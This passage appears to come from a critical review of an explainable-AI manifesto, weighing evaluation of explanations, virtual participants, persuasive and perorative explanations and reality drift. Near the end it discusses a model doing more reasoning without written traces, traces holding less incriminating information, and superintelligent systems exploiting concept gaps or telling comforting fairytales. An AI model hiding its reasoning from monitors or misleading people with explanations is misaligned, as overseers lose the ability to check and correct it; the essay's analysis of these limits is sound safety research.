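| Human-centredness | Making explanations understandable; using concept-based explanations; dealing with explanations divorced from reality; uncovering causes that people can act on |
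| Adjustment | Fitting explanations to different stakeholders, domains and goals |
| Negative effects | Preventing explanations that fail or mislead; making explanations falsifiable; preventing abuse by malicious people; preventing abuse by malicious superintelligent agents |
| Society | Attributing originality and detecting plagiarism; supporting the right to be forgotten; addressing the power imbalance between individuals and companies |

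Longo and colleagues accept that the problems overlap. Their closing summary twice lists the problem of adjusting explanations to stakeholders, the second time in place of the problem of explanations that fail or mislead.

### Language models as subjects and authors of explanations

The manifesto mostly treats large language models as things to explain. Existing methods work poorly on them because they contain billions of learned numbers and a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Longo and colleagues put much of their hope in *mechanistic interpretability*, which aims to work out a network's learned procedures by examining its internals. As of 2023, it had worked mainly on small models and toy problems. Researchers have since applied it to a commercial model, in the study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found that the model's description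 of its own method was wrong. This is progress, but adding two numbers is much simpler than a high-stakes task such as diagnosing sepsis.

Language models now write explanations of other AI systems. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested this on 128 people, who saw charts produced by SHAP, LIME and other methods, with and without a language model's description. The descriptions raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26. People who had seen the fewest such charts before gained the most.

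These people may well have understood the charts better, but the experiment measured only whether they felt they did. Researchers would have to define understanding before they could measure it.

### What counts as understanding

Philosophers disagree about whether a false explanation can give someone understanding. The traditional view is that it can't, because understanding depends on true explanations. Some philosophers allow that even a distorted or false account can help a person understand. Others hold that some of the details may be false, but not all of them.

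This matters for methods like LIME, which approximate a model with a simpler one. A strict traditionalist would deny that the simpler model helps a clinician understand the sepsis tool at all. Longo and colleagues don't choose between the views, though they note that Andrés Páez, one of the 19 authors, took a more pragmatic view in earlier work. For a hospital, the middle position is probably the most useful, provided that somebody decides which details may be false. Giving lactate 20 points instead of 19 does no harm, but citing lactate when the tool relied on the patient's ward could do a great deal of harm.

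Longo and colleagues also distinguish understanding a single prediction from understanding the whole model. For example, when the hypothetical three-input tool gave an 80% risk for the patient whose heart rate, breathing rate and lactate were all high, SHAP attributed 25 points of that risk to heart rate. A clinician who reads the shares for all three inputs knows, in one sense, why the risk is 80%.

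Suppose her next patient has only a high heart rate. If she adds the 25 points to the 10% risk for normal readings, she will expect 35%, but the tool gives 60%. To predict that, she needs to know that either a high heart rate or fast breathing alone is enough to add all 50 points. The explanation of the first patient's score was correct, but it didn't help her understand the model.

Another clinician might predict the 60% score correctly because she has seen hundreds of the tool's scores, without knowing the rule behind them. Longo and colleagues call this *functional understanding*, a grasp of which outputs go with which inputs, and suspect that it is enough for most users in many situations. It may be enough on a busy ward, but it comes from experience with past patients, so it could fail with an unusual one, and it wouldn't help her explain the score to a patient's family.

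Functional understanding is easy to test, since researchers can ask people to predict what a model will do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests whether language models' explanations of their own answers help people make these predictions. Its 28 volunteers were all students, and 18 of them gave themselves the highest rating for familiarity with language models. Longo and colleagues complain that XAI researchers have long made methods that mainly their peers can understand, and results from a sample like this can't show whether a nurse would predict a model's behavior as well as these students did.

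### Explanations for different people

Nurses, managers and regulators need to know different things about the same tool, so Longo and colleagues want explanations that fit the *stakeholder*, the *domain* and the *goal*. In their examples, a business person cares about the effect on profits, while a technical person wants to check that the system works as designed. An explanation of a self-driving car's behaviour should cover whether the car followed regulations, while a clinical explanation should focus on the patient. A data scientist may want to improve a loan model, a regulator to check its fairness, and an applicant to learn why it rejected her application.

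The manifesto offers few details on how to do this, beyond combining methods, writing guidelines for each domain and letting users refine explanations by interacting with them. Since then, ISO/IEC (2025), a partnership of two international standards bodies, has published a technical specification on explainability, TS 6254. A technical specification is less settled than a full international standard. TS 6254 covers the aims of ten groups, from developers and auditors to the people affected by a system's decisions, and the life of an AI system from conception to retirement. It also classifies methods by what they offer, including how complete and deep their explanations are.

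ISO/IEC describe the specification's purpose as setting out methods and advising which aims they suit. A hospital that uses it as a checklist when buying a sepsis tool can get help choosing a type of explanation for its nurses, but the advice doesn't show whether the vendor's version of that explanation is any good.

Paterakis and colleagues propose using a language model to run several explanation methods and rewrite the results for a domain expert, a data analyst or a data scientist. This would be convenient, but Durán and Jongsma's objection to heatmaps also applies, since a nurse can't easily check whether rewriting the results has changed their meaning.

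Tailoring explanations to different people also multiplies the testing. If each of the ten groups in TS 6254 had three goals, a vendor would have to test 30 versions in every domain. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (2025) concludes that testing with users isn't feasible on such a scale, and proposes simulating the users with language models.

### How rarely researchers test explanations with people

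Researchers often don't test explanations with people, even when they have only one to test. Longo and colleagues cite a survey of 127 works on counterfactual explanations, of which only 36 (28%) tested the explanations with people. Few compared one approach with another.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) arrived at a far lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on XAI in a database of academic literature, of which 253 had phrases such as "human feedback" or "user interview" in the title or abstract. They read those 253 and found that 128 had tested explanations with people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

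The true share is almost certainly higher. The search required words like "user" or "human" next to words like "experiment" or "evaluation", but not "study", so it would usually miss a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues reply that even if their figure were ten times too low, the share would be only 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that about one in five papers had tested with users. The share depends heavily on which papers researchers count, but it is low in all these surveys.

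Some of the tests were also poor. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part. Others relied on questions like "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?", to which a persuasive explanation would easily get a yes.

Longo and colleagues also want a common framework for evaluation, so that researchers can compare results. Studies with people are still far from having one. The 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used at least 13 measures of reliance, besides questionnaires about trust. Researchers can't choose one of these and drop the rest, because the things they measure don't always change together. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations improved understanding but not reliance, and another in which people relied on the AI more while their trust stayed the same.

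The manifesto recommends Quantus, a software package with more than 30 measures of explanation quality. Such software makes it easier to compare methods, but it scores explanations without involving users. Longo and colleagues criticise this practice when they ask for more human studies.

### Virtual participants

Human studies have their own problems, such as small, unrepresentative samples. Longo and colleagues suggest supplementing these studies with *virtual participants*, AI programs that simulate users. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models in this way to test concept-based explanations on a scale that would be impractical with people.

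Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, checked whether virtual participants give the same results as real ones by adapting five published human studies for 14 language models. In one of the original studies, healthcare professionals used explanations to improve a model, and in another, people rated how likely they were to see a film after reading different reasons for recommending it. Kenny and colleagues wanted to know whether the language models would rank the explanations in the same order as people did, though they didn't expect the scores themselves to match.

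Suppose that real clinicians average 74 right decisions without explanations and 83 with a good one, while virtual clinicians average 84 and 87. The virtual clinicians score too high both times but still show that the explanation helps. The order is certain to be right if

$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

where *μ* is the human average in each condition and *ε* is how far the virtual average is from it. Here the errors are 10 and 4. They differ by 6, which is less than the 9 points between the human averages.

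Real explanations rarely make that much difference. The average gain in Haag's meta-analysis was equivalent to about one more correct decision per 100 patients, so virtual clinicians would have to be wrong by almost the same amount in both conditions to guarantee that they rank the two correctly. They are therefore most reliable for the large effects that a modest human study would also detect.

The average rank correlation with the human results was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. All 14 models had a positive average across the five studies. But three of the studies compared only three conditions, and ordering three conditions at random gives a positive correlation half the time. Models that did well in one study also didn't always do well in another. Claude 4.8 Opus matched the human order exactly for teaching and for reliance on AI advice, but scored −0.5 in the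 study about improving a model.

In another task, which involved classifying text, the language models did so well without explanations that there was little room for improvement. Kenny and colleagues left this task out of their main analysis. A language model simulating a nurse could have the same problem if it has more medical knowledge than the nurse it simulates.

The results don't support the hope in the manifesto that virtual participants would make samples more representative. Asking one model the same question 300 times shows how much its answers vary, not how a newly qualified nurse's answers would differ from a consultant's. Kenny and colleagues make this point and want virtual participants to complement human studies, not replace them. A developer with ten candidate explanations could reasonably use the method to decide which two or three to test on real clinicians.

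### Longer justifications for less trustworthy systems

Better testing would be especially valuable for the manifesto's *multi-faceted explanations*, which would describe how a system works and justify relying on it with evidence that it is accurate, safe, lawful and fair. For example, a clinician might see the readings behind a sepsis alarm and how often the tool has been right about similar patients. SHAP doesn't show whether the alarm is right, because its shares add up whether or not the patient has sepsis.

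Longo and colleagues also suggest adjusting the explanation to how trustworthy the system is. A highly trustworthy system would need only a simple explanation, while one below a set threshold would need an extensive justification.

This could backfire if justifications raise trust. Suppose clinicians rate their trust in a good tool at 3.8 out of 5 and in a worse one at 3.6. If extra text comes with only the worse tool and raises trust by the 0.26 points that Truss and colleagues found, clinicians will trust the worse tool more, at 3.86.

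People may also follow the worse tool more often without getting better at spotting its mistakes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when the predictions came with a neutral or mildly persuasive explanation, but their accuracy did not change significantly. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. Extra acceptance does little harm if a tool is nearly always right. But if the tool is right 60% of the time and its explanations are equally persuasive whether it is right or wrong, about four in ten of the extra acceptances will be mistakes.

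None of these experiments compared short and long justifications of a system's reliability, so the danger is plausible but unproven. Length alone may not matter much. In Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment, people agreed with the AI about equally often whether they saw a short or long version of its reasoning.

The content probably matters more. A vendor that has to justify a weak tool will be tempted to argue for it, whereas a geriatrician who is told plainly that the tool was right about only 4 of 10 older patients without a fever ought to trust it less. The proposal would be safer if systems below the threshold had to come with a longer account of their known failures, and if hospitals stopped using the worst systems. It would also fit better with the manifesto's remark that a bad model is sometimes not worth explaining.

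Researchers could settle the matter with Jacovi and Miller's test for warranted trust. They would give clinicians a good tool with a short explanation and a worse one with a long justification, then see which tool the clinicians trusted and followed more.

### Perorative explanations

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* divides remedies for overreliance into those that teach people how reliable a system is and those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves. Multi-faceted explanations are the first kind. The manifesto's *perorative explanations*, which argue for several competing answers, are the second. A peroration is the end of a speech, where a lawyer sums up to win over the court. Longo and colleagues accept that explanations persuade people, and want to limit the harm by presenting a persuasive case for the opposing side too.

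Experiments from the past two years partly support the idea. Palod and colleagues' results were encouraging, but their study was too small to rule out chance. *From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) tested contrasting explanations as clinical decision support. Cabitza also co-wrote the manifesto. Participants' confidence rose, particularly for complex diagnoses, but less experienced users benefited less, perhaps because weighing two cases takes more mental effort.

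Higher confidence is welcome only if the diagnoses are right. The result for less experienced users is more worrying because, in the earlier experiment with heart traces, the residents were the ones whose trust in AI rose significantly. The doctors who most need protection from a persuasive explanation may therefore benefit least from hearing the opposing argument.

Opposing explanations could also create a false balance. If 95 of 100 patients with certain readings have sepsis and 5 are bleeding internally, two equally persuasive paragraphs could make the diagnoses seem equally likely. Giving both probabilities with the arguments would help, if the tool can estimate them well. If the patient has a third condition, neither paragraph will cover it.

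*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) studies a more radical design, in which the system makes no recommendation and shows evidence for and against each option only when the user asks. This prevents users from accepting a recommendation uncritically. But most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment never clicked on a source, and a busy clinician might not ask for the evidence either.

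### When people have no word for what the model found

Even two well-argued cases would be of little use if the model based its answer on something neither could describe. Longo and colleagues call this *reality drift*. As AI systems become more capable, they may use concepts that humans lack and perhaps can't learn, so any explanation in familiar terms will increasingly misdescribe what the system does.

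Suppose the sepsis tool detects a pattern in the tiny variations between heartbeats, and medicine has no name for this pattern. So the explanation uses the nearest familiar phrase, "irregular pulse". Every doctor on the ward may find that sensible, but some patients with the pattern have a pulse that is regular by any ordinary standard, and some patients with an irregular pulse don't have the pattern.

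Longo and colleagues propose holding someone accountable for how such systems perform, and choosing forms of explanation that tests could show to be false. They also want researchers to develop *ontologies*, organised sets of concepts and the relations between them, that would adapt as the systems change but stay within the limits of human understanding. Society would then have to learn the new concepts. The proposal is vague about how to do this, and holding someone accountable for a system can't help people understand concepts that are beyond human comprehension.

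Falsifiability is the more useful part of the proposal because it makes the drift measurable. A hospital could have cardiologists label 1,000 recordings as regular or irregular and check how often the labels match the tool's pattern. "Irregular pulse" is a good enough translation if they match on 980 recordings, but it is seriously misleading if they match on only 600, even if nobody can say what the right explanation would be.

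Recent language models have made a related problem more pressing. Davies and Bearman found that GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without a written trace, so people have less of its reasoning to read. This also limits what people can learn from an explanation, but it differs from reality drift because the unwritten reasoning might use ordinary concepts.

The manifesto's strongest version of this worry concerns superintelligent agents, future systems so capable that people might be fundamentally unable to understand them. Such a system could deliberately exploit the difference between its concepts and ours. Longo and colleagues warn that the harm could be unlimited if people relied on explanations alone for safety. They conclude that explainability should be only one part of "every safety toolkit", and that nobody should build powerful superintelligent systems without strong reasons to believe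 the systems share our values. They also doubt that formal verification, or proving mathematically that a system will behave well, could always make up for the limits of explanations.

The advice to combine several safety tools holds with or without predictions about superintelligence. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's traces contain less incriminating information than its predecessor's, which is reason enough not to rely on traces alone. The manifesto says little about which other tools to use or how to combine them, but a hospital could start with the trials and monitoring that advocates of testing recommend.

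Longo and colleagues underestimate the risk from systems that aren't hostile. They write that, at worst, cooperative agents would work for us and "tell us fairytales that make us content". But a cooperative system can still be wrong, and a comforting story about a wrong diagnosis is an example of their own white-box paradox.

### No order of priority and few tests of success

Longo and colleagues observe in their introduction that researchers don't agree on priorities, but the manifesto doesn't rank its own problems, so it doesn't help researchers decide whether to work on human evaluation or plagiarism detection first. This matters because the manifesto has been influential, with 313 citations in the Scopus database.

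Better evaluation is a sensible place to start, because most of the problems that concern users depend on it. For example, the proposals for reality drift require falsifiable explanations, and fitting explanations to nurses requires a way to tell whether nurses understand them.

The manifesto also seldom specifies how to tell whether a problem has been solved. For example, it recommends a shared platform, workshops and grants to encourage interdisciplinary work, but funders could provide all of these without improving explanations. It comes closer to giving a test for the right to be forgotten, where Longo and colleagues want assurance that a generative model can no longer produce data like those of the person who asked to be removed.

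Researchers could set similar tests for many of the other problems. They might count an explanation as understandable if, after seeing it, nine in ten nurses can predict how the sepsis tool's score will change when a reading changes. A remedy for misleading explanations would have to lead clinicians to accept fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more correct ones. An explanation written for nurses should help nurses more than the one written for engineers does.
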